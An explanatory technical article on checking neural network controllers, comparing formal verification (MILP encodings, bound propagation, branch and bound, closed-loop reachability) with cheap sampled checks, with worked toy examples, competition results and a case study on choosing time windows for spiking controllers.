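# Combining formal verification with cheap sampled checks for neural network controllers

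## Neural network controllers and the two ways of checking them

A neural network controller is a trained network that takes the state of a physical system as input and outputs a command to it. Control engineers call the physical system, or the mathematical model of it, the plant. The controller and plant form a closed loop, where at every control step the command changes the plant's state and the controller uses the new state to compute the next command. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), where xₜ is the state at step t, π is the controller and f is the plant.

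Anyone who wants to put such a controller in a car or an aircraft needs some reason to believe that it will not do something dangerous. The two broad ways to get one are formal verification and sampled checks. Formal verification proves by computation that a property holds for every input in a stated set, or finds an input that breaks it. A sampled check runs the controller on a finite set of inputs and tests the property on each. It usually takes far less computation, but it covers only the inputs tested.

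### Adaptive cruise control

A car with adaptive cruise control holds the speed its driver sets and drops back when the car in front gets too close. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to do this as a test case for their verification tool. The network has 5 layers of 20 neurons. A radar measures the gap to the lead car and the relative speed, and every 0.1 seconds the network issues an acceleration command. The plant is a set of equations of motion for the two cars.

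Their safety requirement is that the gap stay at or above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which makes 52 metres at 30 m/s. In the scenario they studied, the lead car is 59 to 62 metres ahead when its driver suddenly brakes, and the following car is doing 30 to 30.5 m/s, so the gap starts between 6 and 10 metres above the minimum. The question is whether the gap stays large enough for the next 5 seconds, which is 50 control steps, from every starting state in those ranges.

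With a linear plant, Tran and colleagues proved the system safe when the lead car started at 27 to 30 m/s and found it unsafe in every slower band they tried, down to 24 m/s. When they added a small friction term to the equations, the same network failed in every band, including those they had proved safe.

They call this surprising and attribute it to the network having trained on the frictionless model. That explanation may be incomplete. At 30 m/s the friction term reduces a car's steady acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s², and the two plants also differ in that the linear one moves in discrete steps and the other continuously. Whatever the cause, the network's weights were the same in both results, so safety in this sense is a property of the loop formed by the network and a particular plant.

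### Accuracy, range and safety over time

Closed-loop safety is the hardest of three properties that people check in a controller. The easiest is accuracy. Developers often have a reference controller that they already trust and want a new one to match, perhaps because the new one uses less energy. They run both on N sampled inputs and average the squared differences between the outputs, which gives the mean squared error (MSE):

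MSE = (1/N) · Σ (new(xᵢ) − reference(xᵢ))²

In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) apply this measure to spiking neural networks, whose neurons accumulate input over several time steps and emit pulses when it crosses a threshold. They compare each spiking network with the conventional network they converted it from, and estimate the error from 5,000 random samples. This only requires running the two networks many times, but the result is an average, so a large error on a few inputs may barely change it.

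The safe range requirement is stricter. The controller's output must stay inside a fixed interval for every allowed input, so a single violation breaks the requirement even if the average is good. Gupta and colleagues show a controller for a double pendulum that meets its error bound but leaves its safe range.

Gupta and colleagues derive the interval from a reference network that they assume is safe. They compute bounds on its outputs over a box of starting conditions and require the spiking version to stay within them. Two of their test cases are cruise controllers, one with 3 hidden layers and one with 5. Over the same starting conditions, the safe range is about −1.46 to −0.73 for the first and about −8.82 to −6.85 for the second. These ranges don't overlap, so every command that is acceptable from one controller is a violation from the other. The interval therefore describes the outputs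 of a trusted network, and it is a good safety requirement to the extent that the trust is justified. It is also fairly loose, since a broken controller that output −1 whatever the traffic was doing would satisfy the first range.

Safety of the closed loop over time is harder still to verify, because a dangerous command can look harmless when the controller issues it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle so fast that no command, including braking, can now prevent the collision. The mistake happened some steps earlier, when each command may have been within its allowed range. To rule this out, a verifier has to work with the reachable set, which is all the states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states.

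In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) distinguish open-loop verification, which concerns only a network's inputs and outputs, from closed-loop verification, which concerns how the network and plant act on each other. They describe the closed-loop problem as often even more difficult. Their test case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by a wing-mounted camera, and they ask whether it stays on the runway and whether it heads for the centre. Neither question can be answered from a single steering command. Gupta and colleagues limit themselves to open-loop verification, taking their safe ranges from a single control step and leaving the full loop to future work.

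These tests are ordered by difficulty, but a controller can pass a harder one and still fail an easier one. For example, it can keep a car safe while driving quite differently from its reference.

Closed-loop verification is an active field with its own friendly competition at the ARCH workshop. Gupta and colleagues took their five test controllers from the 2019 and 2022 rounds. The 2026 round had four participating tools and 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, 2026).

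### What a proof covers and what a sample covers

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put the verification problem in a form that is general enough for most purposes. Choose a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The task is to show that for a network f,

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

If the requirement is a safe range, Y is that interval. The same form fits the closed loop if x is the starting state and f(x) is the whole run from that state.

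A counterexample is an input x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y, so the property fails. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example in which f(x) = x, inputs must be within 0.1 of 1, and the property requires the output to be at least 1. The input 0.99 is allowed, but its output is also 0.99, so the property does not hold.

A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Usage varies slightly. Liu and colleagues call a method incomplete if it reports false violations, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts false counterexamples against soundness. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always printed "unknown" would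 be sound, but it is hard to be sound and also reach a verdict reasonably often.

Many sound methods give up completeness for speed by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output or state and usually some impossible ones. If the whole set lies inside the safe set, the controller is proved safe. If part of it lies outside, that part may include outputs or states the controller can actually produce, or it may come only from the approximation. Kresse and colleagues likewise note that a controller with one of their certificates is safe, but that failure to get a certificate does not show that a controller is unsafe.

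Tran and colleagues checked a safety property on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Their exact method gave an answer for all 45, while their main over-approximate method left 16 undecided. For closed loops there may be no complete method, because exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

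A sampled check has a different gap, which is that it can't test every input. Liu and colleagues point out that the input space is effectively infinite. It is technically finite because computers store numbers to finite precision, but a controller with five 32-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible input patterns, and even a million samples cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Every combination of the two methods relies on the fact that one failing sample refutes a claim about every input, while passing samples alone cannot prove it because an untested input might still fail. A failing sample is as conclusive as a counterexample from formal verification, even if it was generated at random, provided that it lies in the allowed set. Passing samples guarantee nothing about the points between them without further information, such as how fast the output can change from one input to the next.

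The cruise control experiment works this way. When the over-approximate analysis finds a possible violation, the tool simulates the loop from 1,000 random inputs. If any run breaks the safe distance, the verdict is "unsafe". If all 1,000 pass, the verdict is "unknown". Passing simulations alone never make it "safe", however many there are. Similarly, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification, the general name for searching for an input that breaks a specification, as effective at finding bugs but offering no guarantee of correctness when it finds none.

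Passing samples can support a weaker claim than a proof does, that failures are rare when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution, and this is enough for some purposes. Because a failing sample is conclusive, it makes sense to look for one before attempting a proof. Gupta and colleagues do this by running the formal verifier only on controllers that have passed simulation.

### A toy controller

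A controller with one input and one output is small enough to check completely by hand, and it can still go wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Let the input x run from 0 to 1. One can picture it as the gap to the car in front, as a fraction of the radar's range, with the output as a throttle setting. The safe upper limit on the output is 1. The reference controller is

r(x) = 0.5x

and the learned controller is

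c(x) = 0.5x + ReLU(60(x − 0.99))

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. It is the usual source of nonlinearity in networks of this type. The learned controller is a tiny neural network. Since x is never negative here, 0.5x equals 0.5·ReLU(x), so two hidden neurons are enough to build the controller.

The way to analyse c exactly is to split the inputs according to what the second ReLU does.

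- **x ≤ 0.99.** The quantity inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and c(x) = 0.5x. This rises with x and reaches at most 0.495.
- **x > 0.99.** The quantity inside is positive and passes through unchanged, so c(x) = 0.5x + 60x − 59.4 = 60.5x − 59.4. This also rises with x, and at x = 1 it reaches 1.1.

The maximum is therefore 1.1, at x = 1, so the controller violates its limit of 1. The counterexamples are exactly the inputs where 60.5x > 60.4, which means x > 60.4/60.5, or about 0.99835.

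This is a small example of formal verification. The two cases cover every number from 0 to 1, and the function is a straight line within each case, so its extreme values are at the endpoints. The same algebra that refutes the limit of 1 would prove a limit of 1.1.

Suppose a sampled check tests the learned controller at 100 evenly spaced inputs, from 0.005 to 0.995 in steps of 0.01. All of them pass, and the largest output is just under 0.8, which looks like a healthy margin. The controller matches the reference exactly at 99 of the 100 inputs, so the average error would be low and give little warning of a problem. Shifting the grid up by 0.005, so that its last point is 1, makes the check fail.

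The hand proof was short because only one ReLU could switch between its two cases. The cruise controller that Tran and colleagues trained has 100 neurons.

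## Why exhaustive verification is expensive

Verification researchers call a ReLU neuron unstable if its input is positive for some allowed network inputs and negative for others. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases to check, so k of them give up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off. The network is a linear function within each combination. If all 100 neurons of the cruise controller were unstable, there would be up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

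Most of those combinations are impossible, because the neurons share inputs. In a layer of k ReLUs fed by n varying inputs, each ReLU switches on or off at a flat boundary. These boundaries divide the input space into at most C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,n) regions, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from k. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists five inputs for the cruise controller: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. The set speed and time gap are constant in the braking scenario, so only three inputs vary. The first layer of 20 neurons then makes at most 1,351 regions, compared with about a million combinations of on and off. Each later layer can divide every region again, so five layers give at most 1,351⁵, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Checking that many regions, at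 a million a second, would still take over 140 years. A spiking network adds more combinations, because each neuron may fire or stay silent at every time step.

Exact solvers avoid listing the regions one by one. A common approach is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the encoding adds a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and constrains the output y by

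y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver can discard many combinations at once if it shows that none of them can violate the property, but it still has one yes-or-no variable per unstable neuron. Li and colleagues say that MILP and similar methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors and parallel computation.

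### What NP-completeness implies

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Sasaki and colleagues credit to *Reluplex*, a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Here, checking a counterexample takes one run of the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast algorithm for any one of them would lead to fast algorithms for all of them, but nobody has found one.

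A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a classic NP-complete problem. To turn it into a network, give each variable an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true, and write "is false" as 1 − x. For a clause with statements a, b and c, compute

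1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each clause term is 1 if at least one of its statements holds and 0 if none does. To rule out values in between, the network subtracts a penalty of x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The output is the sum of the clause terms minus the penalties, and it reaches m exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Proving that the output always stays below m is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

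This is a worst-case result. Unless all NP problems turn out to have fast algorithms, every sound and complete verifier, however well engineered, will be slow on some networks. But it is weak evidence about any particular controller. Unstable neurons multiply the cases a verifier must check, and the puzzle network has one for nearly every clause and variable, whereas a trained controller may have only a handful over a small box of states.

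The cruise controller is one easy instance. All four tools in the 2026 ARCH-COMP round proved it safe over 5 seconds of driving, each taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to run. The plant included air drag, but the lead car started faster and further ahead than in the tests where Tran and colleagues found violations.

### Bounds and splitting

Practical verifiers mostly compute bounds instead of tracking every case. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. It is sound and takes little more computation than running the network a few times, but the bounds are often much wider than the true range.

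Two neurons are enough to see why. Let

c(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1

The output is 0 for negative x, equals x from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. If the safe limit is 0.6, this controller is safe. Over the whole input range, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic subtracts the smallest value of the second from the largest value of the first, which gives an upper bound of 1. This bound is too high because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. The first ReLU is 1 only at x = 1, where the second is 0.5 rather than 0.

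Linear bound propagation, the basis of the verifier α,β-CROWN, keeps some of this information by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, the upper line is the chord u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. Using the chord for the first ReLU and the lower line for the second gives

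c(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

With a slope of α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75. The bound is 1 with α = 0 and 1.5 with α = 1, so a badly chosen slope can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN tunes its bounds by gradient ascent. In this example, even the best slope leaves the bound above 0.6, so the verdict would be "unknown".

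Branch and bound overcomes this by splitting the problem into smaller ones. Here, it can split the input range at 0. On the left half, both ReLUs are off and the output is exactly 0. On the right half, the first ReLU is simply x, only the second is unstable, and a slope of 1 gives c(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both halves stay under 0.6, so one split proves the controller safe. Interval arithmetic can also prove this, but it needs at least five pieces, because for x above 0.5 it overshoots by the full width of each piece. Verifiers often face this trade-off, since tighter bounds take longer to compute but require fewer pieces.

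The looseness builds up in deeper networks because each layer's bounds determine l and u for the next layer, and a wider interval [l, u] puts the chord further from the true function.

A tool can cut along an input, as above, or along a neuron, by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, can cut inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Cutting all k unstable neurons gives an exact answer but can create up to 2ᵏ pieces. The method works well when quickly computed bounds settle most of the pieces early. It also runs well on graphics processors, where Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. Cutting inputs becomes slow as their number grows, since halving each input of a 12-input controller once makes 4,096 boxes.

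### Errors that feed back through the loop

Forward reachability extends these bounds from a single command to a whole run. The tool first bounds the commands that the controller can issue from the set of starting states. It then applies the plant's equations to those states and commands to get a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from that set at the next control step. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the loop is safe.

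The next step treats any impossible states in the set as real, so the error can grow with each step. Suppose the plant is a position x that moves at the commanded speed, and the controller issues the command u = −x ten times a second. Each step multiplies the true position by 0.9, so it shrinks towards zero. But if the analysis records only that x and u both lie between −r and r, and not that they always have opposite signs, the computed range for the next position is ±1.1r. If x starts within ±1, then after 10 seconds the true position is within about ±0.00003, while the computed set is about ±13,800.

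Real tools keep much more information than this, but they can still fail in the same way. On a spacecraft docking benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report that simulated runs looked stable while the set computed by CORA, a reachability tool, grew uncontrollably over time.

A verifier can keep the relation between state and command for several steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concrete analysis, which draws a new box around the states after every step, from symbolic analysis, which handles several steps in one optimisation problem. Symbolic analysis gives tighter sets, but its optimisation problem contains a separate copy of the controller and plant for every step.

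Nonlinear plants add further errors. A linear program can't represent a sine in the equations of motion, for example, so the tool has to enclose it in something simpler. Two of the ARCH-COMP tools, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, use Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that covers the approximation error.

A higher control frequency means more steps for the same physical time. In the example above, the computed set after 10 seconds is ±1,024 with one command per second, ±13,800 with ten and about ±20,000 with fifty. The growth levels off because a shorter step gives each command less time to move the plant. However, the number of times the tool must analyse the controller keeps rising with the number of steps, from 10 to 500.

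In the CartPole benchmark, a moving cart balances a pole. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers seconds 8 to 10, so a proof must cover 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets more conservative, which prevents most tools from succeeding. Only CORA produced a proof, and only for a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume.

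Control frequency can also change the verification result. The single-pendulum controller violates its requirement if it updates continuously, as the tool immrax assumes, but the other three tools proved that it meets the requirement at 20 commands a second.

### Working backward from the end of the run

In a forward analysis, errors have had the most time to accumulate by the last steps. The FABRIC method replaces some of these last steps with backward analysis, which starts from the unsafe region or the goal and computes which earlier states lead there. Akinwande and colleagues do at least three-quarters of the steps forward because a backward step usually takes more computation.

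Proving that the loop avoids an unsafe region requires computing the states from which it could enter that region during the backward steps. This set has to be an over-approximation, because leaving out one dangerous state could make the proof wrong. The loop is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe region and the last forward set doesn't touch the backward set. Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires states from which it is certain to arrive, so the backward set has to be an under-approximation. The proof succeeds if the last forward set fits entirely inside the backward set.

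The over-approximation comes from a MILP that encodes the controller and an enclosure of the plant. For each state variable, the solver finds the smallest and largest values from which the system could reach the target in one step, and these bounds form a box. The first solve limits the earlier state only to the system's whole operating domain, so the box is loose. The method then uses the box as the new domain and solves again, repeating until the box stops shrinking much. On a benchmark where the controller sets the orientation of a rigid body, this refinement made the box about 200 times smaller.

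The under-approximation combines sampling with proof. The variant that FABRIC uses draws sample states from the over-approximation and keeps those that provably land in the target. It then fits the largest box it can inside the region that these samples span. A forward reachability computation must then confirm the whole box, and if that fails, the method searches again inside the box.

The table gives times in seconds for the largest controllers tested, which have twice as many neurons as the ARCH-COMP controllers they imitate. In the first row, the controller steadies a cart on a spring by turning a weighted arm.

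| Test case | Forward only | FABRIC, reach goal | FABRIC, avoid unsafe region | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Simplified car | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Rigid-body orientation | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

One forward run is enough to check both properties, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so the last column is the fair comparison. There, FABRIC is nearly 8 times slower on the cart, where there was little time to save, about half as fast on the orientation problem, and 3.7 times faster on the car.

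The choice of baseline matters more than any of these ratios. The forward-only method encodes the plant and controller as combinatorial problems, which Akinwande and colleagues describe as more precise but substantially more computationally demanding than propagating sets. It took 1,158 seconds on a car controller of the original size, 500 neurons. Three ARCH-COMP tools that propagate sets verified the original controller in 7 to 11 seconds. The comparison is rough because the controllers and machines differ, but the gap of around a hundredfold is far larger than FABRIC's gain from working backward.

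### Scale and run times in 2026

Verifiers attempt much larger networks when there is no loop to analyse. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition on networks in isolation, had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks range from about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million, while the cruise controller has about 1,800. Time limits average about 2 minutes for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and 20 minutes for the large classifier, and a timeout scores zero.

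A network's presence on that list shows that teams try to verify it, not that they succeed. The control-related entries are also much smaller than the classifier. One on the stability of controllers has 275 parameters, and one on approximating a controller has 203,000.

Quickly computed bounds seem to be enough for some problems, even without splitting. Ladner and colleagues list SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation once or twice. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools, although all four entered fewer benchmarks.

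The closed-loop controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows results for some of them, with all tools running on the same server.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 100 | 50 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Simplified car | 500 | 50 | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s |
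| Quadrotor | 192 | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Navigation, standard training | 128 | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 128 | 30 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |

CORA reported results for 23 instances, the most of any tool. It proved 14 (including CartPole on its reduced starting set), refuted 7 and left 2 undecided, and 19 of the 23 took under 10 seconds. Refuting a property tends to be quick because CORA starts with random simulations and, if one breaks the requirement, only has to repeat that run with reachability analysis. The repeat is needed because simulating a continuous plant introduces small numerical errors.

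Verification time for the quadrotor depends heavily on the tool. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour, while CORA finished in about half a minute. JuliaReach completed a proof only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions.

Some writers, as recently as 2025, have put the limit of closed-loop reachability at controllers with hundreds of neurons. This roughly describes the controllers that people test, but size fits the evidence poorly as an explanation of what stops the tools. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and differ in their training, yet CORA took 180 times longer on one than on the other. The 500-neuron car controller was among the easier cases. The docking controller is about the same size and nobody has verified it on its full starting set, but Sasaki and colleagues attribute that to its nonlinear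 safety requirement. They link the CartPole failures to the control frequency.

Akinwande and colleagues varied network size more directly. With four times as many neurons, the forward-only analysis took 2.2 times as long on the car problem and only 3% longer on the orientation problem. These increases are far below the exponential growth possible in the worst case, but the experiments cover only a few controllers, the largest with about 1,000 neurons.

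The length of the run, the width of the starting set and how developers train the controller all seem to matter at least as much as the neuron count at this scale. ARCH-COMP results don't show what happens with much larger networks, because the competition used the same 12 benchmarks in 2026 as in 2025. CROWN-Reach's developers say their bound propagation scales to very large networks, but a closed-loop proof also needs the plant analysis to scale.

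## A worked case: choosing the temporal window of a spiking controller

Spiking networks interest control engineers because they can run on neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's neurons and can use much less energy than conventional processors. They are hard to train directly, so a common approach is to train an ordinary ReLU network and convert it. Gupta and colleagues convert theirs with Nengo, a software framework for building spiking networks. Nengo keeps the original network's layers, weights and biases and replaces each ReLU with a spiking neuron.

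After the conversion, the designer still has to choose the temporal window T, which is the number of time steps the spiking network runs to produce one command. A longer window usually brings the output closer to the original network's, but it takes more time and computation, and the whole run has to fit into one control period. If the controller issues a command every p seconds and each time step takes e seconds, T can be at most p/e, rounded down. For example, the cruise controllers issue a command every 0.1 seconds and Gupta and colleagues assume 0.02 seconds per step, so T can be at most 5. The limits for their other controllers are 20 and 25, which also depend on assumed step times rather than measurements on a chip.

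The task is to find the smallest temporal window T within the limit that keeps the MSE against the original network no higher than its bound and keeps the controller in the safe range.

### How a spiking neuron imitates a ReLU

A spiking neuron stores a number called its membrane potential. At each step, it adds its weighted input to this number. If the total reaches the threshold, which is 1 by default in Nengo, the neuron emits a spike whose size is the total rounded down to a whole number, and it keeps the remainder. If the total is below the threshold, it emits nothing and keeps the total. Some versions also leak, meaning they multiply the stored potential by a factor λ at every step.

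Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no leak. The inputs are 5 and 2 at every step. Hidden neuron A receives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 per step, and neuron B receives −0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The output neuron adds their spikes at each step, and the network's output is the average of these sums over the window.

| Step | A: total | A: spike | B: total | B: spike | Sum of spikes | Average so far |
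|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A ReLU network with the same weights would output 4.6 + 0.5 = 5.1. The spiking network outputs 5 after two steps, is further from 5.1 after three, and first reaches 5.1 at step 10.

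The error comes from the potential that remains in each neuron when the window ends. With no leak, everything a neuron receives either leaves as spikes or remains as potential. For a constant input S ≥ 0, the average spike over T steps is therefore S − P/T, where P is the remaining potential, between 0 and 1. Each hidden neuron's average is too low by less than 1/T, which lowers the controller's output if the neuron's output weight is positive and raises it if the weight is negative.

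*All in one timestep* (2025), a paper on the energy use of spiking networks, also notes that a longer window reduces this rounding error for neurons whose spikes are all the same size. It proposes using spikes of several sizes instead of a long window. The neurons that Gupta and colleagues use already produce spikes of several sizes.

If errors shrink like 1/T, the MSE should shrink like 1/T². The published measurements fit this closely for three of the five controllers. For the linear inverted pendulum, the MSE falls from 13.03 at T = 1 to 0.132 at T = 10, and the MSE multiplied by T² stays between 12.8 and 13.4. The two cruise controllers show the same pattern. A developer could have predicted from the first measurement alone that the inverted pendulum would need T = 10 to get below its bound of 0.15.

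The single pendulum's MSE is much less regular. For example, it rises from 0.0069 at T = 7 to 0.0083 at T = 8. One possible reason is that neurons in deeper layers receive input that fluctuates from step to step, and they can't cancel a spike they have already emitted. A neuron that receives +1 and then −1 spikes at the first step, although its average input is zero and a ReLU would output zero. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the cruise controllers have more layers and follow the 1/T² rule closely.

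Since a longer window can be worse, a search for the smallest acceptable T has to try every value in order, starting from T = 1.

### Encoding the spiking network for a solver

To prove that the output stays in the safe range, Gupta and colleagues write the whole computation as a MILP and give it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Take one hidden neuron at one time step. Let s be its total potential, x the result of applying a ReLU to s, A the size of the spike, and q a variable that is either 0 or 1. The constraints are

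x ≥ 0, x ≥ s, x ≤ s + M·q, x ≤ M·(1 − q)

A ≤ x, A + 1 ≥ x + ε, with A a whole number that isn't negative

The top line is the ReLU encoding for ordinary networks with two changes. It uses the big-M method, which replaces the separate bounds on each neuron with one large constant M, and the ReLU is off when q = 1 instead of when q = 0. M has to be larger than any potential the neuron can reach, or the constraints would exclude some of the network's real behavior.

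The bottom line rounds x down. If x is 4.6, A can be at most 4.6 and must be at least 3.6 + ε, where ε is a small positive number, so A has to be 4. The ε matters when x is a whole number. If x is 5, both 4 and 5 would satisfy the constraints without ε, but only 5 does with it. The neuron then carries s − A to the next step.

The controller's output is the average of the output neuron's inputs over the T steps. The solver searches for an allowed input that puts this average at or below the lower safe limit, and then for one that puts it at or above the upper limit. If the solver shows that neither exists, this proves that the output stays between the limits for every allowed input.

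Each hidden neuron needs one yes-or-no variable and one whole-number variable per time step. The single pendulum's controller has 50 hidden neurons, so a window of 20 steps needs about 1,000 of each. The ReLU network it came from would need at most 50 yes-or-no variables and no whole-number ones. Converting a controller to save energy can therefore make it much harder to verify.

The program can't have used the values of M and ε given in the published encoding. Gupta and colleagues give M as +∞, which would leave M·q undefined when q is 0. They describe ε as very small but give it as −∞, which would make the constraint on A + 1 meaningless and let a neuron emit a smaller spike than it should, or none. They presumably used a large finite M and a tiny positive ε, but they don't give the values.

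The choice of ε affects the proof. With ε = 0.001, no whole number satisfies the constraints when x is 4.9995, so the solver would rule out any input that produces this value, and the proof would not cover it. The listed constraints also omit the neurons' biases, the limits on the inputs and the condition that the input stays the same throughout the window. Anyone who reimplements the method has to add these.

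### The order of the checks

Starting from T = 1, the method takes each window through up to four steps:

1. Run the original and spiking networks on 5,000 random inputs and compute the MSE of each output. If any MSE is above the bound, go on to the next T.
2. Run the spiking network on 500 random inputs. If any output leaves the safe range, the window has failed the range requirement, so skip to step 4.
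3. Ask the solver whether any allowed input can break the lower or upper limit. If none can, return T as the answer.
4. If the range requirement failed, compute how far the outputs can actually go. Return T if the developer accepts that wider range, and otherwise go on to the next T.

The accuracy check comes first because controllers with short windows tend to be inaccurate, and Gupta and colleagues expect inaccurate ones to be more likely to leave the range.

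The range check seems easy to improve. Step 1 already computes 5,000 outputs of the spiking network, and comparing them with the safe range would take almost no extra computation. If those outputs all come from allowed inputs, the range check would then have 5,500 samples instead of 500.

To find the largest possible output, step 4 uses the solver to check whether the output can reach each of a series of values, because Gupta and colleagues found that maximising the output directly often timed out. The search starts from the output that the counterexample produced and raises the value in steps of 0.01, up to five times, until the solver proves that the output can't reach it. The maximum must then lie between the last two values. The search picks a random point between them, tests it first with samples and then with the solver, and keeps the part of the interval that contains the maximum.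 It stops when the interval is no more than 0.001 wide. A similar search finds the lower end of the output range.

If the solver runs out of time on a question, the search assumes that the output can reach the value. This is cautious because it can make the reported range too wide but not too narrow. However, in the published pseudocode, if the solver hasn't proved a bound after five increases, the search continues as though it had, and may return an unproved limit.

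The pseudocode also starts the search at the safe limit, whereas the text starts it at the counterexample's output. Only the text's version fits the results. At T = 4, the single pendulum's reported upper bound is 0.248 above the safe limit, but five increases of 0.01 from that limit would have covered only 0.05.

### Results on five controllers

The table shows what happened to each window that Gupta and colleagues tried.

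| Controller | Hidden neurons | Largest T allowed | MSE bound | Dropped on MSE | Refuted by samples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 10 | 25 | 0.15 | 9 | 0 | proved at T = 10 |
| Double pendulum | 50 | 25 | 0.10 | 5 | 0 | proved at T = 6 |
| Single pendulum | 50 | 20 | 0.05 | 3 | 17 | no window found |
| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 60 | 5 | 0.002 | 2 | 3 | no window found |
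| Cruise control, 5 hidden layers | 100 | 5 | 0.001 | 2 | 3 | no window found |

Of the 46 windows, the accuracy check dropped 21 and the 500 random samples refuted 23. Only 2 needed a proof, and both proofs succeeded. The reported total times were 0.071 seconds for the inverted pendulum and 3.736 seconds for the double pendulum, on a 1.3 GHz processor.

With the assumed step times, both successful windows fit within the control period with time to spare. The inverted pendulum's controller needs 0.02 seconds of a 0.05-second period, and the double pendulum's needs 0.048 seconds of a 0.2-second period.

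For the other three controllers, every window that was accurate enough had a violation that 500 samples could find. This may have more to do with how the requirement was set than with a weakness in spiking controllers. The safe range comes from the original network, so if that network's outputs already reach the edge of the range, any rounding error in the wrong direction there, however small, is a violation.

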